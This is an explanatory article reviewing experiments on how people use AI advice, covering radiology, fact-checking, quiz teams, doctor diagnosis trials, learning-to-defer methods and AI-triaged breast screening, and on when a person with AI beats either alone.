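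The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Before they started, they read how it had performed against radiologists in earlier research and looked at fifty examples of its output. With the AI's help, the average gap between their estimates and its own shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

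The AI made little difference on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. It helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined what they saw with what the AI reported. An ideal reasoner would give full weight, or 1, to each source of evidence. The radiologists gave a weight of 0.88 to their own evidence and only 0.26 to the AI's. The weights act as powers on the odds:

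Final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25), and the AI's reading is strong enough to multiply those odds by ten. If the AI has picked up something she missed, she should move to odds of 2.5, or 71%. With the estimated weights, her odds are 0.30 × 1.82, or about 0.54, which is only 35%.

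The radiologists made a second mistake, which has the opposite effect. They treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray and partly overlapped. If the AI is reacting to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, its reading adds no new information and she should stay at 20%, but she still moves to 35%. The same move is too small when the AI has detected something she had not considered.

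Underweighting alone would have made the AI less useful but not harmful, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The model reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions only if it includes the second mistake. The figure of 0.26 comes from a version of the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap. A version in which they fully account for it gives 0.53 but fits the data less well. In both versions, radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading.

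### What raises and lowers reliance

**Difficulty and time.** None of these experiments varied difficulty on its own. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made the puzzles harder in practice, cutting unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People opened the AI chat no more often under the limit (50% of puzzles) than without it (54%), but they became worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When people under time pressure consulted an AI that was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 6% of the time, compared with 20% across all the experiments. In the first experiment, participants who did worse on a separate reasoning test, and who presumably found the puzzles harder, were also more likely to follow wrong advice.

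**Confidence in oneself and in the AI.** In Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people checked grammar, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, they either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them, and then saw the correct answer. They repeatedly reported how accurate they thought the AI was and how confident they were in themselves. The odds that they let the AI answer were about 21% higher when they rated its accuracy 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their self-confidence was 10 points higher. People therefore seem to weigh the AI's chance of being right against their own, roughly as they should under the expected-value account, although their estimates may be far off.

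Self-confidence protects people less from bad advice once they have seen it, because the advice itself can raise their confidence, as the AI's answer did on the film questions. If a manager asks a worker "Are you sure?" after she has read the AI's output, her reply may mainly reflect how convincing the output was.

General attitudes also matter. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. Biswas and colleagues found that people who were more inclined to trust automation or who rated higher on AI literacy expected higher accuracy before they had seen any results.

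**Expertise.** Online participants adopted wrong film answers while radiologists kept to their own readings, but this contrast does not establish that novices overrely on AI and experts underrely on it. The radiologists' experience did not reliably predict which of them gained from the AI. According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, those with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more. Experts can also both overrely and underrely on AI during the same task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) followed 23 expert quiz players through 24 matches in which they chose when to use AI agents. They missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them in 1.5%.

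**Seeing the AI make mistakes.** Algorithm aversion implies that a few visible mistakes reduce trust more than they should. Biswas and colleagues compared people's reactions with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a new observation should change a belief. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. One mistake should lower her estimate to 63%. Averaged across successes and failures, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as the rule required. They learned too slowly, which is a different problem from overreacting to mistakes.

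Shaw and Nave's third experiment also complicates the older finding. Participants who were paid for accuracy learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, so those who had followed bad advice found out. This group rejected wrong advice twice as often as the control group and followed right advice slightly more often. These results cover only puzzles on which participants opened the chat, so some people may have stopped consulting the AI. Neither experiment repeats the 2015 study, and aversion may still be common where people can turn to a human forecaster instead.

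**Carrying beliefs from one task to another.** A person who has watched a chatbot correct her grammar badly may doubt its travel plans. Biswas and colleagues found that a 10-point higher belief in the AI at the end of one task raised people's starting belief in the next by 3 to 4 points. They treat any such carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That is too strict for real systems, since a model that is good at one task may well be good at others. In the experiment, the AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures for every participant, so after doing well on one task it was bound to do worse, on average, on the rest. The carryover therefore misled people more than it might in ordinary use.

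Richardson and colleagues found that when one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones (cited in Biswas et al.). If an office introduces a weak tool first, its staff may be reluctant to use a better one later.

**Incentives.** Paying people for accuracy raised correct answers with the AI by 5 to 7 points on the film questions. Payment combined with feedback raised accuracy on the reasoning puzzles by 15 points when the AI was wrong. In the radiology experiment, a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effect of the AI.

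Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment which one worked. The type of task probably mattered too. People who doubt the AI's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle can check it by adding up the prices, but if they have forgotten the colour of a football shirt, they can't recover it by thinking harder. Payment can then only encourage them to ignore the AI, look elsewhere or decline to answer.

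### How much the design of the experiments explains

Much of the conflict between studies comes from whether researchers made the AI give wrong answers, because this determines which mistakes people can make. If someone accepts 80% of an AI's answers, whether they are right or wrong, her results over 100 cases depend on how often the AI is right.

| AI answers that are right | Wrong answers she accepts | Right answers she rejects |
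|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 80 | 0 |
| **50%** | 40 | 10 |
| **90%** | 8 | 18 |

She behaves the same way in every row, but she appears to overrely severely on the AI in the first and mainly to underrely on it in the last. The film experiments resemble the first row. Their AI was almost never right, so there was almost no good advice for people to neglect. The puzzle experiments resemble the middle row. The radiologists worked with an AI that was usually better than they were, so they had many more chances to lose accuracy by neglecting its advice.

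The radiologists moved their estimates only slightly towards the AI's, while people answering film questions often accepted its answer outright. The AI's error rate does not explain this difference. The film participants knew little about the films and got only about 28% of the questions right without the AI, so they had little basis for questioning a fluent reply. The radiologists had their training and the X-ray. They also received a probability, which they could combine with their own estimate, while the film participants received a statement to accept or reject. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes.

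An organisation therefore needs to know how often its AI is wrong before it tries to change how much staff trust it. Suppose a training course makes the person in the table warier of all the AI's answers, so that she accepts 60% of them instead of 80%. If the AI is always wrong, she avoids 20 bad answers in every 100 cases, but if it is right 90% of the time, she avoids only 2 bad answers and rejects 18 more good ones.

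## Testing whether a person with AI does better than either alone

Staff can follow most of an AI's good advice, reject much of its bad advice and still do worse than the AI would alone. An organisation should therefore run a trial before dividing any work, comparing people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. If people with the AI do better than both of the others, the result is called complementarity.

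### Why the AI needs a score of its own

Many trials compare people with and without the AI but don't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows what such trials can miss. It used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

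| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| **Bird pictures** | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

People and AI together did better than either alone only on the bird pictures. On the hotel reviews, the AI tool raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone scored 4 points higher than people using it. Without the AI-alone scores, the hotel-review tool would look like the bigger success.

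The comparison is fair only if the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with AI all handle the same cases. If clerks get Monday's claims without the AI and Tuesday's with it, an easier batch on Tuesday can be mistaken for a benefit of the AI. A simple solution is to have the AI answer every claim, then send each claim at random either to a clerk who sees the AI's answer or to one who does not.

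The arms also need the same measure of success, one that reflects the cost of mistakes. Suppose that on 1,000 claims the AI alone makes 80 small errors costing £100 each and 5 serious ones costing £10,000 each. Clerks using the AI make 100 small errors and 2 serious ones. The AI alone makes fewer errors, 85 against 102, but they cost £58,000, while the clerks' errors cost £30,000. The comparison should also include the cost of staff time.

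Small differences take many cases to detect. Suppose that in every 100 claims, clerks correct 6 of the AI's wrong answers but change 10 of its right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of 4 percentage points. The organisation would need about 780 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual 5% significance level, and more if only a few clerks took part.

Where the law requires a person to decide, the AI cannot work alone, so the tool is worth having if people decide better with it than without it. The AI-alone score is still useful because it shows how much of the AI's accuracy is lost in the way people currently use it.

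### The average result across experiments

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. An effect size here is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers compare tests marked on different scales. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

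| Experiments | People with AI compared with the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| **Deciding between set options** | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| **Creating something, such as a text or image** | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| **People stronger than the AI** | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| **AI stronger than people** | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

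The estimated gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that an AI can take over, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

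They also suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but the pattern could arise even if they aren't, because people who favour their own answers lose less by it when those answers are usually better. The clerk in the earlier example was right on 10 claims that the AI got wrong, and the AI was right on 20 that she got wrong. If she accepts half the good corrections and resists 85% of the bad ones, she scores 78.5, below the AI's 80. If the 10 and the 20 were swapped, making her the stronger one, the same habits would give her 82, above the 80 she would score alone.

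Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of these older experiments used simple classifiers, so the averages may not describe work with current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026, the agents had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

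Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone. The other 397 could not show whether adding a person lowered the AI's score. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models, and only small samples of the agents' work were checked.

In both meta-analyses, the results varied so much between experiments that the average cannot predict what will happen in a particular office. The update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that split the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a split fixed in advance, too few to settle whether dividing the work helps.

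### Quiz teams that beat both people and AI

The quiz matches in *AI, Take the Wheel* show that people and AI can do better together than either does alone. Each team of players chose two of 16 AI agents to work with. On some questions, an agent could buzz in and answer by itself, and the team could only choose whether to mute it for the rest of the game. The researchers recorded 387 of these delegation decisions. On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw their two agents' answers and then gave a final one. The researchers recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer on these questions.

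| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| **Players, before seeing the agents' answers** | 42.8% |
| **One of the team's two agents, picked at random** | 59.4% |
| **The right agent whenever either was right, picked with hindsight** | 77.6% |
| **Players with both agents** | 81.7% |

The teams did better than someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe. They could do so because the players were sometimes right when both agents were wrong.

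The tournament made it easier for people with AI to do better than either alone than it would be in most offices. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI could make up for each other's weaknesses. Each agent could usually play for only one team per round, so most teams could not have the strongest agent. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and an organisation free to use an 80% agent for everything would gain much less from adding people. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

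The players made few mistakes in using the agents' answers, and these clustered in cases where an agent agreed with them. The published version of *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that when one agent backed the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, the players failed to switch 60.7% of the time. When players and agents disagreed, using the agents' stated confidence to choose between the answers worked about as well as chance.

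Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their agents than by leaving them on, and muting captured 79% of the possible gain. Teams usually muted an agent too late, after it had already lost them points. Over the rounds, they got better at choosing between agents that disagreed, going from 27% correct to 75%, so a one-session trial may underestimate what a team can do after practice.

### Doctors who scored below the AI they used

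Trials with doctors have mostly found that AI helps them, but that doctors using it do no better than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know who wrote each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

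GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, but giving doctors access to it made almost no difference to their scores. Some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and doctors with access to it may come from the instructions the model received, because the researchers had refined those for the AI-alone arm and the doctors wrote their own. The AI-alone score came from only three runs through six cases.

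*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 70 doctors, the same cases and a customised GPT-4. Doctors pasted in the case and, in one version, their own answers. The system then gave its own assessment and could list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Doctors scored much higher with the system than with reference sources alone. Their scores were close to those of the AI alone, with no detectable difference, though the trial scored only 30 AI-alone responses.

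Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (June 2026) reported results with a newer model, GPT-5, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Their 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could list three possible diagnoses for each difficult case.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goh and colleagues, GPT-4** | 74% | 76% | 92% |
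| **Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4** | 75% | 82% (doctor first), 85% (AI first) | 90% (87% in the preprint's results section) |
| **Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5** | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The kidney specialists lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected themselves in 85 of 178 cases. Only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after bad advice, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the doctors resisted GPT-5's mistakes.

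This trial also shows why a study needs a separate group of people working without AI. Doctors who knew that advice was coming got 25.4% of cases right on their first attempt, while those who never saw any advice got 37.2%. Chance may explain the difference, or the doctors expecting advice may have tried less hard. A before-and-after comparison would have put the AI's benefit at 32 percentage points, while the comparison between groups puts it at 20.

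The most recent trial is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026), in which thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included a correct diagnosis in their top three in 62.3% of cases on their own and in 74.6% with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Their results with the assistant did not differ significantly from the assistant's own, but the study was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction. The assistant's own score also depended on the doctors, because it worked from the patients' answers to their questions.

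Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten that met their criteria. In the studies that compared doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI, the doctors with AI did not always beat the AI alone.

### Whether a person adds anything beside a stronger AI

Some doctors now question whether they should supervise AI at all. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an August article in the medical journal *JAMA* which argues that a doctor's supervision may sometimes make care less accurate, because doctors sometimes misjudge when to trust a model. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection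 of tasks.

The evidence from written cases favours the *JAMA* article. Whyte is right that such cases leave out much of a doctor's job. Goh and colleagues also warn against using their result to justify AI diagnosis without oversight, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the information. But even a doctor who is needed to examine the patient may make the diagnosis worse by overruling the AI.

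A person and an AI system may do better together because they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either people or AI systems, because each side's errors tended to cancel out the other's.

Different mistakes make a gain possible without guaranteeing it. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a clerk gets 70.

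| | Clerk is wrong wherever the AI is wrong | Clerk is right on 6 of the AI's 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases where only the clerk is right** | 0 | 6 |
| **Cases where only the AI is right** | 20 | 26 |
| **Best possible joint score** | 90 | 96 |

A clerk who shares all the AI's mistakes can only lower its score. A clerk who makes different mistakes could raise the score from 90 to 96 if she overruled the AI only when it was wrong and she was right. But when they disagree, the AI is right in 26 cases and she is right in only 6, so if she overrules it in a random quarter of these cases, the score falls to 85.

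The office could instead send all 32 disagreements to a senior colleague. If he picks the right answer 90% of the time, whichever side gave it, the joint score rises to about 93. If he is right less than 81% of the time, the office would do better to keep the AI's answers. A second AI with different weaknesses might do the clerk's part for less money, so it is worth adding to the trial as a fourth arm.

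This only works if each side answers before it sees the other's answer. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but found signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answers influenced its analysis anyway. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that such influence can help or harm. An office can avoid the problem by giving the AI only the case file and saving its answer before the clerk enters hers.

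## Choosing which cases the AI decides and which a person decides

People and AI systems often make different mistakes, so an organisation can gain by giving each the cases they handle better. The simplest rule is to send every case to whichever is more likely to get it right. Suppose 80% of an office's claims are typed and the rest handwritten. The AI is right on 95% of typed claims and 70% of handwritten ones, while the clerks are right on 85% of all claims.

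| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| **Clerks decide everything** | 85% |
| **AI decides everything** | 90% |
| **AI decides typed claims, clerks decide handwritten ones** | 93% |

The 93% figure holds only if clerks do as well on handwritten claims as on claims in general. If they get only 75% of handwritten claims right, the split's accuracy drops to 91%. If they get fewer than 70% right, the office would do better to leave everything to the AI. The office therefore has to measure the clerks' accuracy on the claims they would receive.

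### Learning to defer

Computer scientists train models to follow this rule with a method called learning to defer. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave a model the option of passing a case to a person instead of answering. Each training example includes the case, the right answer and a person's answer. The model loses a point if it answers wrongly or passes on a case that the person got wrong. Over many examples, it learns to pass on the kinds of case that the person is more likely to get right than it is, without anyone having to specify them.

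The method's weakness is that it treats the recorded human answers as fixed. Once the system is running, people may see the AI's probability, take less care when it is close to 0 or 100%, or notice that they now receive only difficult claims. Any of these can change how often people are right.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how misleading such records can be. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment described earlier.) Participants judged whether statements were true. Without AI, they were right on 61% of the statements that the AI rated as probably false and 74% of those it rated as probably true. When they knew the AI's rating, they were right on 73% and 78%. A designer who relied on the unaided records would have underestimated how accurate people are when they know the AI's rating, for both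 groups of statements.

### Measuring people's accuracy at each AI probability

Agarwal and colleagues replace the fixed human score with a curve, *V*(*x*). Here *x* is the AI's probability that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) is the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see *x*. The method has five steps.

1. Calibrate the AI's probabilities, using past cases with known answers, and take the corrected figure as *x*.
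2. Show *x* to people on a sample of cases, and record how often they are right at each value.
3. Work out how often the AI would be right alone, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. At 0.8 it answers "true" and is right 80% of the time. At 0.1 it answers "false" and is right 90% of the time.
4. Automate the case if the AI's figure is higher than *V*(*x*), and otherwise pass it to a person.
5. Use the shape of the curve to decide how much of the AI's assessment that person should see.

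The next table applies the fourth step to four points on the curve that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | People who see the probability | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **24%** | 76% | 73% | AI |
| **50%** | 50% | 62% | Person |
| **57%** | 57% | 64% | Person |
| **81%** | 81% | 79% | AI |

An ideal reasoner would never score below the AI, because she could always copy its answer when she had nothing better. So if accuracy is all that matters, automation is worthwhile only where people use the AI's probability badly. An office may also automate cases to save staff time. Either way, the cut-offs do not guarantee a particular error rate among the automated cases, so approving those cases for release requires a separate statistical check.

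The fifth step depends on whether *V* is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. If *V* is convex, people do at least as well when they see exact probabilities as when they know only the average. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 24% and half 81%. People who see the exact figures are right on 73% of the first half and 79% of the second, or 76% overall. If they knew only the average probability, about 52%, they would be right on about 63%. When the whole curve is convex, the office should show the AI's exact probability on every case it passes on.

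The curve can bulge upwards instead if people stop looking carefully when the AI's probability is high or low. A less precise signal might then keep them paying attention. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment with recruiters by Dell'Acqua (2022), in which a less precise AI led to better decisions overall because people put in more effort.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or the mix of cases behind an average. For example, people who see "70%" must do equally well whether the AI gave every statement 70% or gave half of them 50% and half 90%. If this assumption holds, designers can measure *V* once and predict the results of arrangements that nobody has tried.

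The assumption fails if people and the AI find the same cases easy. For example, the AI may be certain that half the statements in a batch are true and half are false, while people see only the average of 50%. If those statements are also obvious to people, people will score far higher on them than on statements the AI really cannot judge.

### The fact-checking experiment

The statements in the experiment came from a database built on Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. They could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct judgement plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy.

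Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI alone when it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, getting 62% of those statements right, but worse when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Even so, the curve of their accuracy against the AI's probability was close to convex, so Agarwal and colleagues predicted that people would do best with the exact probabilities.

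They then used the curve to design five policies, which they tested in September 2024 on 2,000 other people, who judged eight statements under each policy. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

| Policy | Predicted correct | Observed correct | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest** | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
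| **AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability** | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| **People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings** | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| **People decide everything and see the AI's probability** | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| **People decide everything without AI** | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Full automation would have scored 73.3%. The best policy scored 1.6 percentage points higher than full automation and 2.6 points higher than AI-assisted people, and it took less than half as much of people's time as AI assistance did. Both score differences were statistically significant.

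Showing people the AI's probability on the statements passed to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. *V* is nearly flat in the uncertain range, so people hardly do any better when they learn that the AI's probability is 45% rather than 60%. The AI's advice was much more useful when people had to decide every case, because it then included the cases on which the AI was confident. In that situation, three ratings worked as well as exact probabilities.

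An organisation still has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the staff time. For every 1,000 statements, the best policy produced 16 more correct answers than full automation and took about five and a half hours of staff time, or roughly 21 minutes per extra correct answer. That may be worthwhile for a newspaper facing a libel suit but not for a site sorting trivia questions.

The predictions were within 1.6 points of the results for all five policies. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted. Statements the AI was confident about were probably also slightly easier for people, which violates the main assumption. This matters less for the best policy, because people see each statement's own probability rather than an average over easy and hard ones.

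Agarwal and colleagues estimated that separate cut-offs for stronger and weaker participants would barely raise accuracy. They also built a statistical model that combined people's judgements with the AI's probabilities as well as possible. It scored 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the best policy, so collecting a human judgement on every statement would have added little.

### Why people scored below an AI they could have copied

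Participants were too sure of their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ideal reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points, correcting overconfidence alone by 1.7 points, and correcting the weight people gave the AI by 0.1. These estimates assume that all participants combined the evidence in the same way.

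The radiologists in the earlier experiment, by contrast, mainly gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this. But an office should find out which problem its staff have before choosing a remedy, since telling these fact-checkers that the AI was accurate would probably have achieved little.

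### The human share with a newer model

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the best split would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They kept the 2024 curve for people and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of the newer model. This analysis used a sample of 5,000 statements, so its GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
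|---|---|---|
| **AI decides everything** | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| **People decide everything and see the AI's probability** | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| **Best split between AI and people** | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| **Share of statements that people decide** | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| **Gain from the best split over the AI alone** | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but this would hardly change the overall score. Passing 100 statements to them would add about three right answers with Sol, compared with five with GPT-4o. Most of these statements are near the cut-offs, where people and the AI do about equally well. Asking people to decide everything with Sol's help would now lower accuracy by more than three points.

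The small remaining gain may be an overestimate. Nobody tested the new split on people, and the statements that Sol cannot settle even with a web search may be harder for people than those GPT-4o could not settle. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol's real accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, which leaves less room for people to improve on it.

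An office can repeat this calculation for each new model it considers, using only the model's calibrated probabilities on old cases and the curve it has already measured for its staff. It should measure the curve again if the staff's skills or working methods have changed.

### Who should do the assigning

In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers set the cut-offs and software applied them. An organisation could also let each worker choose which cases to hand to the AI. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared these approaches using 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photograph, people chose from ten labels and earned 5 cents if they were correct. The AI was an image classifier that labelled 77 of the 100 correctly.

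The first study took place in August 2018 with 449 people. Some worked alone. Others knew the AI's overall accuracy and could press a button to hand it a photograph. In another arrangement, the AI passed a photograph to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, which was people's average accuracy, and kept the rest.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| **People alone** | 71.7% |
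| **People who could delegate to the AI** | 74.0% |
| **AI alone** | 77.0% |
| **AI that could delegate to people** | 87.0% |
| **Always right when either the person or the AI was right** | 89.9% |

When the AI chose which cases to delegate to a person, the combined result came close to the best possible score. It was better than the AI's result alone in 143 of the 146 pairings of the AI with a person, so even people who were much worse than the AI usually helped. When people chose which cases to delegate to the AI, they did worse than if they had delegated every case, and their small gain over working alone could be due to chance.

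People delegated sensibly on easy photographs, rarely handing over the ones that nearly everyone got right. But they handed over only a little under a fifth of the photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, and were no more likely to hand over one that almost everybody got wrong than one that most people got right.

A second study, with 453 people, tested whether a good rule for delegating would help. Participants rated their certainty on each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate any photograph they rated below 4, and for another group the software delegated those photographs automatically. Both groups delegated much more than people without a rule. The automatic rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points, but neither group did detectably better than the AI alone.

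In the published version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they could not assess their own abilities, not because they disliked algorithms. The second study supports the point about algorithms, since people readily followed the rule. But people did have some idea of what they knew. In the group without a rule, they were right on 43% of the photographs they kept when their certainty was 1 and 87% when it was 4, the highest level.

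The 87.0% also needs some caution because people in that arrangement labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers calculated afterwards what would have happened if the AI had passed on only some of them. The calculation assumes that human accuracy is fixed, as learning to defer does. People given only the hard photographs might have tired of them or taken more care.

The AI could delegate well because its probabilities were informative. Its average estimated chance of being right was 76.9%, and it was right on 77 photographs. An overconfident model would keep too many cases unless someone recalibrated its probabilities first. People may also delegate better when they can see the results. The quiz players described earlier, who saw how their agents were doing during each game, got most of the possible gain from muting them. Fügener and colleagues gave no such feedback in these two studies,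 and participants never saw the AI's answers to the photographs they handed over.

For a steady stream of similar cases with known outcomes, the evidence favours having software apply cut-offs to decide which cases go to a person. A clerk may still need a way to take back a case when she has information the model lacks, such as a phone call from the claimant that isn't in the file. The office can record these cases and check whether she was right to take them back.

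### Risk scores in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested assigning work by AI score in Swedish breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although fewer than 1% of the examinations lead to a cancer diagnosis. The trial enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 and randomly assigned half to this double reading and half to a procedure that used AI.

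*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which an AI, Transpara 1.7.0, determined how many radiologists read each examination. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after looking at the images without the marks. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests, and the AI never cleared anyone by itself.

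The following figures for the AI group come from a safety check after about 80,000 women had joined the trial.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–7** | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| **8–9** | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| **10** | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right would not work here. Even among examinations with a score of 10, about 93% did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, so an AI that always answered "no cancer" would usually be right about this group while missing every cancer in it. A screening programme has to treat a missed cancer as much worse than an unnecessary recall, so it cannot use the cut-offs from an experiment in which both kinds of mistake counted equally.

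Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the double-reading group. They found more cancers with AI (338 compared with 262), and the false-positive rate was almost the same.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers would never have harmed them. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. Some of these grow so slowly that treatment does more harm than good, but about half of the additional cases were high-grade and more dangerous.

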